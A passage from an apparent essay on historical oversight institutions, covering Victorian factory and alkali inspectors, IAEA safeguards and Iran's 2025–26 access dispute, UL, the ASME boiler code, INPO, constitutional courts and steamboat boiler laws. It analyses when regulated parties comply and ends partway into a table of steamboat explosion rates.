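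In 1855 the owners formed an association, which petitioned Grey to remove Horner. Grey refused, but he reprimanded Horner for provoking them. Cawood cannot say exactly why Horner kept his post when similar complaints had forced the reformer Edwin Chadwick out of the General Board of Health the year before. By 1856 it was apparently easier for the owners to change the law than to remove the man who enforced it, and that year Parliament relaxed the rules on fencing dangerous machinery.

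### Whether leniency made factory crime normal

Other inspectors were much gentler than Horner. James Stuart, who replaced him in Scotland, preferred to remonstrate with offenders and lobbied ministers to reduce the penalties his colleagues had won. A return of prosecutions reproduced by The National Archives shows that bargaining also affected cases that reached court. William Kirk of Burnley paid £3 for employing two young people without certificates, but escaped a further summons by paying the costs, "in consideration of the state of trade".

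The sociologist W. G. Carson argued in the 1970s that this leniency did lasting harm. So many respectable owners broke the early Acts that punishing them all would have meant putting much of the manufacturing class on trial. In Carson's account, inspectors came to prosecute only the owners who seemed wilful, and to treat other offences as an ordinary part of doing business. He called this the "conventionalization" of factory crime, and thought the attitude outlived the conditions that produced it. He had earlier studied 200 firms in south-east England in the 1960s. All had broken the factory laws, but fewer than 2 percent of the recorded offences led to prosecution.

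Peter Bartrip and P. T. Fenn replied in 1980 that the early inspectors had too little money and too few staff to do much else. The whole inspectorate cost £11,614 in 1847, more than double its 1834 budget. A prosecution took an inspector's time, might fail before a hostile bench, and at best produced a tiny fine.

Suppose an inspector has 100 days. A visit with a warning takes half a day and persuades 40 percent of mill owners to comply, while a prosecution takes four days and persuades 80 percent. The inspector could then bring 80 owners into line with warnings but only 20 with prosecutions. To do as well, each of the 25 prosecutions would also have to scare at least 2.4 other owners into complying, on average. The choice therefore depends on deterrence, and a £1 fine that owners joked about cannot have deterred many people.

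The surviving figures partly support both sides. Horner prosecuted the owners of about one in five of the mills on his first Lancashire tour, so a small staff did not rule out severity, and Stuart's preference for remonstrance looks more like a choice than a necessity. But Horner also complained in 1849 that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions, which gave even a severe inspector good reason to try persuasion. By 1894, the inspectorate was much larger, and Hansard records 3,220 cases in a year, of which the courts dismissed only 75.

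A high success rate may only reflect which cases the inspectors chose to bring, as with the European Court of Justice's record against governments. The dispute over the early period has continued. In 1984 A. E. Peacock published a paper on what he called the successful prosecution of the Factory Acts from 1833 to 1855, and Bartrip replied in *Success or failure?* (1985).

Bartrip and Fenn seem to explain the early years better, at least for Horner, who clearly wanted to punish offenders and found that punishment achieved little. Their explanation is weaker for Stuart and may also be weaker for the 1960s, when mill-owners no longer judged each other's cases, although inspectors by then had far more workplaces to visit.

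### The Alkali Inspectorate

Alkali works made soda for the soap and glass industries by the Leblanc process, which began by treating common salt with sulphuric acid. This released hydrogen chloride, an acid gas that killed trees and crops for miles around. Landowners complained, and the House of Lords held an inquiry under Lord Derby in 1862. The next year Parliament passed the Alkali Act, which required every works to condense at least 95 percent of the gas but let the owner choose the method.

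The first alkali inspector was Robert Angus Smith, a chemist who later helped give acid rain its name. He could enter the works and test their emissions, but to punish an owner he had to sue in a county court. He and four assistants watched about eighty works, while each of the first factory inspectors had been responsible for hundreds of mills. Smith's team also had a numerical standard to check, and chimneys were harder to conceal than the child workers whom mill owners had hidden in latrines.

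By Smith's measurements, the works were soon condensing more than 98 percent of the gas, well above the legal minimum. He thought an inspector should come as a friendly adviser rather than a suspicious opponent. His staff helped managers find faults in their equipment and very rarely took them to court.

Owners already had a cheap remedy, so this friendliness may not fully explain why they complied. In 1836 the manufacturer William Gossage had patented a tower packed with coke, in which water trickled down as the gas rose. Hydrogen chloride dissolves easily in water, so a well-run tower let little of it escape. Owners could also use the acid to make bleaching powder, which became more profitable as methods improved. The cost of complying, c in the compliance condition, was very small, and for some owners it may eventually have fallen below zero.

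Low cost does not fully explain why owners complied, because Gossage's towers had been available for 27 years and the trees were still dying. An owner who ran a tower badly saved a little trouble, and where several works stood close together, a farmer could not prove which of them had ruined a crop. Smith's regular tests identified the source, and when compliance is cheap, even a modest chance of exposure can be enough to secure it.

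The Act's main weakness was that it limited the proportion of hydrogen chloride a works could release rather than the total amount. A works that doubled its weekly production of the gas from 100 tons to 200 could double its release from 5 tons to 10. Damage continued as the industry expanded, and in 1874 Parliament added a limit on the concentration of hydrogen chloride in chimney gas. It also required owners to use the "best practicable means" to prevent other harmful gases from escaping.

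In practice, the inspectors decided what was practicable, meaning what an owner could reasonably do given the available techniques and their cost. This gave them much more discretion than the 95 percent rule had. They could expect more of owners as techniques improved, without a new law from Parliament. But they also had to judge costs that the owners understood better, which exposed them to capture.

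The new standard gave inspectors little power over pollution that was expensive to prevent. The Alkali Acts did not cover coal smoke, which did far more damage to the air of Victorian cities. Cooperation probably helped Smith get honest answers and keep the towers working, but the fact that the towers were cheap better explains why the owners had so little reason to resist.

### How the IAEA's access grew

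The IAEA, which some people propose as a model for overseeing artificial intelligence, had no parliament to give it a right of entry. States had to agree to each extension of its access, and they did so either in exchange for something they wanted or after a failure that frightened them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Its 1957 statute gave it the job of promoting that technology and checking that nobody used the agency's help to make weapons. These checks, called safeguards, include auditing a state's records of nuclear material, sealing containers, installing cameras and sending inspectors. The statute promised inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they needed, but only where a state had accepted safeguards, usually as a condition of nuclear assistance.

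In 1959 Japan became the first state to accept safeguards in return for nuclear material, when it obtained three tons of uranium through the agency for a research reactor. During the 1960s, the agency wrote general rules for reactors and then for plants that made or reprocessed nuclear fuel. The United States and other suppliers also asked it to take over the checks required by their own sales contracts. Under these agreements, inspectors could track what a state had bought, but they had no right to see a second reactor that the state built without outside help.

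The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a larger bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised them help with it, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate on disarmament. The agency then drafted a model for the new "comprehensive" safeguards agreements.

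The International Atomic Energy Agency's comprehensive safeguards agreements covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear material in principle, but inspectors saw much less in practice. West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries did not want inspectors to move freely through their plants and learn trade secrets. On routine inspections, inspectors therefore visited only agreed points in facilities that the state had declared, and checked that the declared material was still there. The agency could request a special inspection somewhere else, but before the 1990s it had never used this power to look for a secret site.

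The gap became clear in Iraq, which had joined the treaty. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council demanded that it give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. The inspectors then discovered a huge secret effort to enrich uranium, the process that makes it usable in a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near those they had been visiting. Iraq had also begun a crash plan to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting.

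Iraq's clean record before 1991 had therefore shown only that it accounted for what it had declared. The new inspectors also had to struggle for access, despite their mandate. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors filmed a convoy carrying away enrichment equipment. In September they surrounded a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the weapons programme. Iraq eventually gave way because it was under sanctions and faced the threat of more bombing. The Security Council had lent the inspectors this coercive power, which the IAEA could not expect to have elsewhere.

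The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could do little in North Korea without the government's consent. Samples taken by inspectors in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its nuclear programme under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. North Korea expelled the inspectors when that agreement collapsed in 2002.

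After Iraq, the agency introduced some reforms under its existing agreements, such as taking swabs for traces of nuclear material in places inspectors could already enter. The rest needed fresh consent, so in 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol for states to sign. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or in some cases two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also check other locations for signs of undeclared work.

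More than 140 states have brought the Protocol into force. Most of them had nothing to hide, so joining meant some paperwork and a few awkward visits, and they learned more about their neighbours. But a state can refuse to join, or sign and never ratify, as Iran did, so the agency gained its best access mainly in countries where that access was least needed.

### Iran's withdrawal of access

Iran had signed the Protocol in 2003, after its secret enrichment programme was exposed, and applied it voluntarily until 2006. It stopped when the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council. In the nuclear deal of 2015, it accepted the Protocol again, along with extra monitoring, in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Both sides had treated inspection as part of a bargain, and Iran responded by cutting back the extra access in 2021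 and taking down monitoring cameras in 2022.

Ordinary safeguards inspections continued, however, and gave the agency a detailed picture of Iran's declared uranium. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, the United States later joined, and they bombed Iran's main nuclear sites over twelve days. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026.

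Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), which describes a confidential IAEA report from November. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5 percent. The agency last put Iran's most sensitive stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month but have been unable to do so since June 2025.

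Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran does not quite deny this. It told the agency it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed, but could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November.

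Iran may be hiding something, and the attacks also gave it an excuse to defy inspectors. But the compliance condition partly explains its position even if it is hiding nothing. Its defiance is already public, so it has no chance of escaping notice. Sanctions and two bombing campaigns have already inflicted much of the harm that other states could threaten. Years of inspections did not protect Iran from attack, so it has less reason to value them. It also worries about where inspectors' information might go. In a letter to the agency, it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential.

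With Iran's consent, inspectors kept visiting its enrichment plants for seven years after the United States abandoned the 2015 deal, despite sanctions, sabotage and the removal of the cameras. The visits ended after members of the agency's own board or their allies attacked the sites. The agency still has its legal rights and says its inspectors could resume work at short notice, but it cannot force Iran to admit them.

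The agency has gone back to bargaining for small amounts of access. In its November report, it encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Among other places, it wants to see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first told it about in June 2025. Inspectors had to cancel their first visit, which was due on the day the bombing began. The agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

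## How standards bodies made their approval worth having

The IAEA has to bargain with Iran for each visit. In 1914, by contrast, about 1,000 factories in the United States and Canada let a private fire-testing laboratory examine their goods, some of them daily, although no law gave its inspectors a right to enter. Manufacturers wanted the laboratory's label because goods without it were becoming hard to sell.

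Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard, but refusing can do a company too much harm. Insurers may charge its customers more, a state may ban its product, or its equipment may not work with anybody else's. If someone gets hurt, the company can't tell a court that it followed accepted practice. Such arrangements raise V, the overseer's value to the actor, in the compliance condition. But they only work if a company that cheats risks losing the approval, so a standards body needs a way to detect cheating.

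### Fire insurers and the UL label

William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected electrical installations at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. Many were new and unproven, but the fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The next year Merrill opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, with $350 of equipment on the third floor of a fire insurance patrol station.

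Underwriters are insurers, and two of their associations, the Chicago Fire Underwriters' Association and the Western Insurance Union, provided the first money. Insurers had good reason to want honest tests, because they had to pay when a faulty switch burned down a warehouse, while the switch's maker might only lose a customer.

UL published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. That December, a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people, and the theatre's extinguishers were useless. Merrill later complained that a man had sold 10 cents' worth of baking soda in a 5-cent tin tube for $3. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces UL's label service, which began in 1906, partly to this fire.

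Merrill explained how a product earned the label in a 1914 speech, which Schulte (2012), in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, reprints:

1. The maker submitted a sample, and UL's engineers tested it in Chicago or New York.
2. A council of 22 experts with long experience in the field reviewed the results. One of them was the head of the federal Bureau of Standards.
3. If the council approved the sample, UL's inspectors visited the factory, tested what it was producing, and put labels on the goods that matched the sample.
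4. In some industries, UL also collected labelled goods after months or years of use, tested them again, and compared their faults.

UL needed the factory visits because a maker could submit an excellent sample and then sell something worse. Merrill thought relying on a single sample test was as outdated as not testing at all. About 60 percent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories. UL used roughly 40 million labels in 1913, up from 30 million the year before and a few thousand when the service began.

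Fire insurers charged less for buildings with approved equipment. Suppose labelled fire doors cost a warehouse owner $300 more than unlabelled ones but save $1,000 in premiums over their life. The maker of unlabelled doors would have to cut its price by another $700 to compete, and might find it cheaper to meet the standard. Many cities also adopted the insurers' National Electrical Code, first published in 1897. City inspectors had no laboratories to test equipment, but they could look for the Underwriters Laboratories (UL) label instead.

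People with insurance have less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but he acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Early fire insurers probably avoided some of this by jointly funding one laboratory, since none of them could then attract customers by accepting an easier test.

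### The boiler code

In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot up through three floors and the roof. Burning coals then set fire to the wreckage. ASME's *Engineering History* counts 58 deaths and 117 injuries, and notes that no state had a legal code for boilers at the time. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015) puts the number of American boiler explosions between 1880 and 1890 at more than 2,000, or about four a week. Some insurers already inspected boilers, but only for owners who bought a policy.

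Massachusetts responded with a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, for example, and covered the performance of plugs and rivets, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. As other states began to write their own rules, manufacturers faced having to build a different boiler for each state, so even a strict national code would suit them better.

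The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was a professional society with no power over boiler makers. It had been considering uniform boiler tests since 1885, and it published its first boiler code in 1915. States then adopted the code as law, and makers that ignored it could not sell their boilers in those states. By 1982, the code applied in 46 states.

The states also gained, because volunteer engineers wrote and updated rules that few legislatures could have written themselves. Insurers helped enforce the code. An inspector, often from an insurance company, checks a boiler during construction before the maker can stamp it with ASME's symbol. By ASME's count, the code now fills 28 books, 12 of them on nuclear plants.

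Boiler explosions later became rare, probably in part because of the code. But steel also improved, welding replaced riveting, and electric motors replaced steam engines in many factories, so fewer people worked near boilers. Ahern's figure is a total rather than a rate per boiler, and it covers a period that ended 25 years before the code began. A fair test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early with those in states that adopted it late.

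### Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which first met in 1986, writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists. Engineers argue over drafts until the chair of a working group judges that they have reached "rough consensus", sometimes by asking the people in the room to hum. Before a specification can become a full Internet Standard, at least two independent implementations of it must work together.

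The IETF cannot punish anyone, and usually it does not need to. A company whose mail server ignores the IETF's mail standards cannot exchange messages with other servers. The failure is obvious at once and mainly hurts that company, so nobody has to check for compliance.

This pressure disappears when adopting a new standard doesn't let a company reach anyone new. The internet's original addressing system, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. In December 1995 the IETF published a replacement, IPv6, which allows vastly more. But a machine that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4, so networks that adopted IPv6 early had to pay to run both systems. Most networks instead had many devices share one IPv4 address.

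At the end of 2012, 17 years later, only about 1 percent of Google's users connected to it over IPv6. By 2025, nearly half did. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses had run out by then, and mobile networks needed addresses for millions of new phones. From June 2016, Apple also required apps in its App Store to work on IPv6-only networks, a requirement the IETF could not have imposed on developers itself.

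Interoperability does even less to encourage compliance when a standard mainly protects strangers. In 2000 the IETF recommended that network operators block outgoing traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood other people's computers. An operator that doesn't do this can still reach the whole internet. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie et al., 2019) found that at least a quarter of the networks tested still let forged traffic out. Many safety standards have the same weakness, because a dangerous product can still be compatible with everyone else's.

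### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They wanted to improve safety and to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC, according to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011).

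*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Rees, is the classic study of INPO. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one operator's plant could turn the public against all operators. Rees calls INPO's method communitarian regulation, meaning that an industry enforces common standards on its own members. INPO did not cooperate with the book. Rees obtained its documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that has to release records because the federal government owns it.

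The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, and described its inspections in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). At that time, a team of about 20 visited each plant every two years. About a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its report. It also watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

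INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At INPO's yearly conference, its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 10 to 15 percent of plants had a 3 or 4, and the chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO announced only the plants with a 1. Executives with weak plants therefore had to face the other chief executives, whose businesses they were endangering and who could lend them staff to fix the problems.

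A poor grade also costs money. The operators insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for plants with good grades. The insurer also requires operators to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. INPO can complain to a utility's board and eventually suspend its membership, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). A suspended utility could therefore have trouble keeping its insurance, and no American operator has ever left INPO.

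INPO took years to become this powerful. Some members challenged it in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Its most important test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected the plant again, but was not satisfied with the company's response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

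The threat of losing a licence made INPO's opinion much harder to ignore. At Peach Bottom, INPO had complained for more than two years with little effect, and the executives lost their jobs only after the NRC had closed their plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission nevertheless treats the case as proof of INPO's influence, and says that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order.

The NRC relied on INPO too. Utilities resisted intrusive government inspection of how they managed their plants, and in the mid-1980s the NRC left much of that inspection to INPO, according to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). INPO also runs the accreditation system for training programmes, and the NRC accepts accreditation as meeting its own training rule.

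Safety improved over the following decades. Stoneturn Consultants found that the average dose among workers who received any measurable radiation fell by more than 90 percent after Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* shows that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from 0.64 per reactor in 1999 to 0.29 in 2008, though the rate jumped to 0.75 in 2003. NucNet reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025.

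INPO's share of the credit is uncertain. Every American operator belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC became stricter at the same time. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats Three Mile Island as a natural experiment in tougher government regulation. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), a study of unplanned outages, describes the safety effort after the accident as led by the NRC. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent a near disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor vessel's steel lid.

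Outsiders can't easily check INPO's work because it keeps its grades confidential. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if its reports became public, and it fought the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep them private. In 1985 the Sillin Report, a review by industry leaders, recommended naming the best and worst plants. According to Stoneturn Consultants, this was the report's only recommendation that the industry rejected.

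The secrecy makes even basic claims about progress hard to assess. INPO wants to halve "consequential events", possible precursors of something worse, by 2030. Its chapter in the NRC report, dated January 2025, says this is "proving to be challenging". A year later its executive vice president, Jeff Place, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true, but the public can't see the figures for individual plants.

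### Who shapes the standards

The companies that have to follow a standard often help write and fund it. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the private bodies that set international product and accounting standards, and surveyed companies in several countries. They found that this technical work is highly political, because choosing between two workable designs can decide which companies have to change their products. Companies had more influence when they learned of proposals early and their national standards body could present a single national position. For product standards, this favoured European companies over American ones, whose many domestic standards bodies competed with each other. A standard can therefore favour some companies even when nobody behaves improperly.

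A worse case involved the boiler code. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, had just won an important customer with a design that included a time delay. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft an inquiry to ASME about time delays, and the chairman drafted ASME's reply. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to suggest that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

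Hydrolevel lost business and sued. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though the men had acted to benefit a manufacturer rather than ASME. Because so many states had adopted the code, a single letter on ASME letterhead could seriously harm a competitor. Companies have more to gain from influencing a standards body as its approval becomes more valuable, but the ruling at least gave ASME a strong financial reason to supervise its volunteers.

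UL and INPO also came to depend on money from companies whose work they judged. UL still had to keep the trust of fire insurers, who would pay if approved goods caught fire. INPO charges its members according to how many sites and reactors they have, and a utility with a bad grade cannot take its money to a more lenient inspector. Utility chief executives dominate INPO's board, but Rees found that it rarely overruled the staff. The executives have a reason not to interfere, since each benefits when INPO is strict with the others. This incentive protects the public less if all the utilities want the same standard relaxed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial while the industry pays for it.

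INPO also stays out of lobbying. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted an oil industry equivalent to do the same and to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had a record of opposing safety regulation. But in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

Self-policing has a poor record when no regulator backs it. After political opposition blocked regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, American utilities adopted a voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

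INPO may soon have less government support too. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by the industry's own safety culture. Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But by April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

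Startups with few assets may have less to lose from an accident than utilities that own many reactors, and they haven't seen INPO make their plants more reliable. One of them, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Insurers may eventually persuade such companies to cooperate, because insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

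## When lawmakers give a weak body legal powers

INPO's grades carried more weight because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, a power Congress had given it. An overseer whose power rests on legislation rather than agreement no longer has to bargain for every visit. But lawmakers who grant such a power restrain either themselves or businesses that lobby hard against it. Some have done so because they expected to lose office and wanted protection from whoever came next. Others did so after accidents killed many people.

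### Courts as political insurance

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg set out the insurance theory of constitutional courts in a 2003 book and defended it before Asian colleagues in a roundtable, *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (Ginsburg, Yeh and colleagues 2008). Parties negotiating a constitution don't know which of them will govern afterwards. A party that may lose wants a strong court where it can challenge the winner.

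Suppose a strong court would cause a party 4 units of harm while it governs, by blocking its policies, and prevent 10 units of harm while it is in opposition. A party with a one-in-three chance of governing can expect the court to prevent 6.7 units of harm and cause 1.3, so it wants the court. A party with a 90 percent chance of governing can expect the court to prevent 1 unit and cause 3.6, so it will prefer a weak court or none. Ginsburg therefore predicts that the more evenly power is divided when politicians write a constitution, the stronger the court will be, with longer terms for judges, for instance, and more people able to bring cases.

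In 1987, three South Korean parties negotiated a new constitution, and none could count on winning the legislature. They created a constitutional court that ordinary citizens could petition. Years earlier, after a court struck down a law, President Park Chung-hee had fired all the judges who voted against his position in the case (Ginsburg 2002, *Constitutional Courts in New Democracies*). Few observers expected much of the new court, but it regularly overturned legislation, and in 2004 it stopped the president from moving the capital out of Seoul.

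In Taiwan, one party, the Kuomintang, dominated. Several parties had negotiated over the 1947 constitution, but the Kuomintang was in sole control by the time it was passed, and it adopted a weaker court than the one first proposed. When the judges ruled against the legislature in the late 1950s, the legislature cut their jurisdiction. In 1960 the judges told the executive to stop running the lower courts, and the executive ignored them for twenty years.

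The judges grew bolder after the party began to tolerate an opposition and could imagine losing. On 21 June 1990 they ordered new elections to replace politicians who had held their seats since being elected on the Chinese mainland in the 1940s. President Lee Teng-hui wanted reforms that these politicians could veto, so the judges needed less courage to order the elections than it might seem.

Mongolia's former communists still dominated politics when the country adopted its 1992 constitution, and the new court's powers were a compromise. The court sends its initial ruling on a constitutional dispute to parliament. If parliament rejects the ruling, the judges sit again and make a final decision.

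At the roundtable, Narufumi Kadomatsu doubted that Japanese politicians thought about courts in this way. Japan's Supreme Court had struck down statutes in only eight decisions, and few politicians seemed to care about them. A more serious problem is that whoever wins the election can cancel the insurance. Ginsburg replied that leaders who do so harm themselves, and gave the example of Boris Yeltsin, who damaged his reputation abroad by suspending Russia's Constitutional Court in 1993. But Yeltsin evidently thought the suspension was worth that damage.

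Russia's regions complicate the theory further. Of the 89 regions, 56 provided for a constitutional court, but by 2004 only 17 had set one up, and two of those had failed. Trochev (2004) found in *Less Democracy, More Courts* that most of the courts appeared where the governor had little fear of losing. In Kabardino-Balkaria, in the north Caucasus, the court opened in 1994. The president had won 89 percent of the vote in 1992, and he won 93 percent in 1997, when he ran unopposed.

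Politicians abolished the courts in places where they really competed with each other. Chechnya's president disbanded the republic's court in June 1993 after it had repeatedly ruled against him. Legislators in Mordovia used their new court to remove the republic's president, then abolished the court in February 1994 after its judges criticised them.

Trochev thinks this evidence refutes the insurance theory, but it seems to count more clearly against the idea that the insurance lasts. Politicians in Chechnya and Mordovia created courts while power was divided, as Ginsburg would expect, but the stronger side could then easily get rid of them.

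The secure governors are harder to explain. According to Trochev, they were thinking about Moscow rather than the voters. Having its own court made a region look more like a state and partly made up for the governor's loss of control over ordinary courts. Calling that insurance against a different rival would stretch the theory to cover both frightened and confident politicians, and then it wouldn't predict much. In *Courts and New Democracies* (2012), Ginsburg quotes a looser rule from Trochev's later work, that rulers tolerate a constitutional court if it brings them important benefits and doesn't interfere too much with their policies. Those two requirements correspond to a high V and a low c in the compliance condition.

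### Steamboat boilers

The insurance theory explains little about the oversight of private business, because a party that loses an election doesn't need a boiler inspector to protect it. But American legislators had a personal interest in boiler safety. Steamboat explosions killed three congressmen and a senator between 1831 and 1838, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*.

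After an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, Congress considered a law but did not pass it. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside the boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. In 1832 a House committee drafted a bill requiring pressure tests every three months, but Congress did not pass that either.

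Three disasters in the spring of 1838 finally led Congress to pass its first steamboat safety law, on 7 July. The *Oronoko* exploded on the Mississippi on 21 April, killing more than 100 people. Four days later the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 136, or 151 by another count. In June the *Pulaski* disaster killed more than 100 off the Atlantic coast.

The law was weak and did not say what a boiler had to withstand. A boat owner asked a federal judge to name an inspector, then paid the inspector $5 to examine the hull and $5 to examine the boilers. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, explains that boats travelled between districts, so owners could shop for the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. Insurers later kept UL strict, but they could not do the same with these inspectors because they had stopped covering steamboat boiler explosions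 by 1842.

The 1838 law also exposed negligent crews to manslaughter charges. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine convictions, and six of those convicted escaped some or all of their punishment. From 1841 to 1848, at least 70 explosions killed more than 600 people, according to The Waterways Journal.

A Senate committee had recommended much of the remedy in 1840, but Congress did not adopt it until 30 August 1852. The new law put nine supervising inspectors in charge of districts around the country. They and the local inspectors below them received fixed salaries, and the fees went to the Treasury. Inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year, using water at one and a half times the permitted working pressure. They also licensed pilots and engineers and could revoke their licences. In one of the first cases, the Cincinnati inspectors suspended pilots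 who had failed to keep sounding their bells and whistles in fog before a collision. In return, Congress gave owners a concession by dropping a rule that had treated any explosion as evidence of negligence.

Deaths then fell. The inspectors counted 315 on the western rivers in the five years after the law, while newspaper reports put the number at 1,571 in the five years before. Newspapers tended to exaggerate. In the late 1850s they reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the true earlier figure was half of 1,571, deaths fell by about 60 percent.

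Traffic was also growing quickly, so a rate is more informative than a count. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how far people travelled on western steamboats each year. Averaging their yearly rates over the five years before and after each law gives:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
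|---|---|---|
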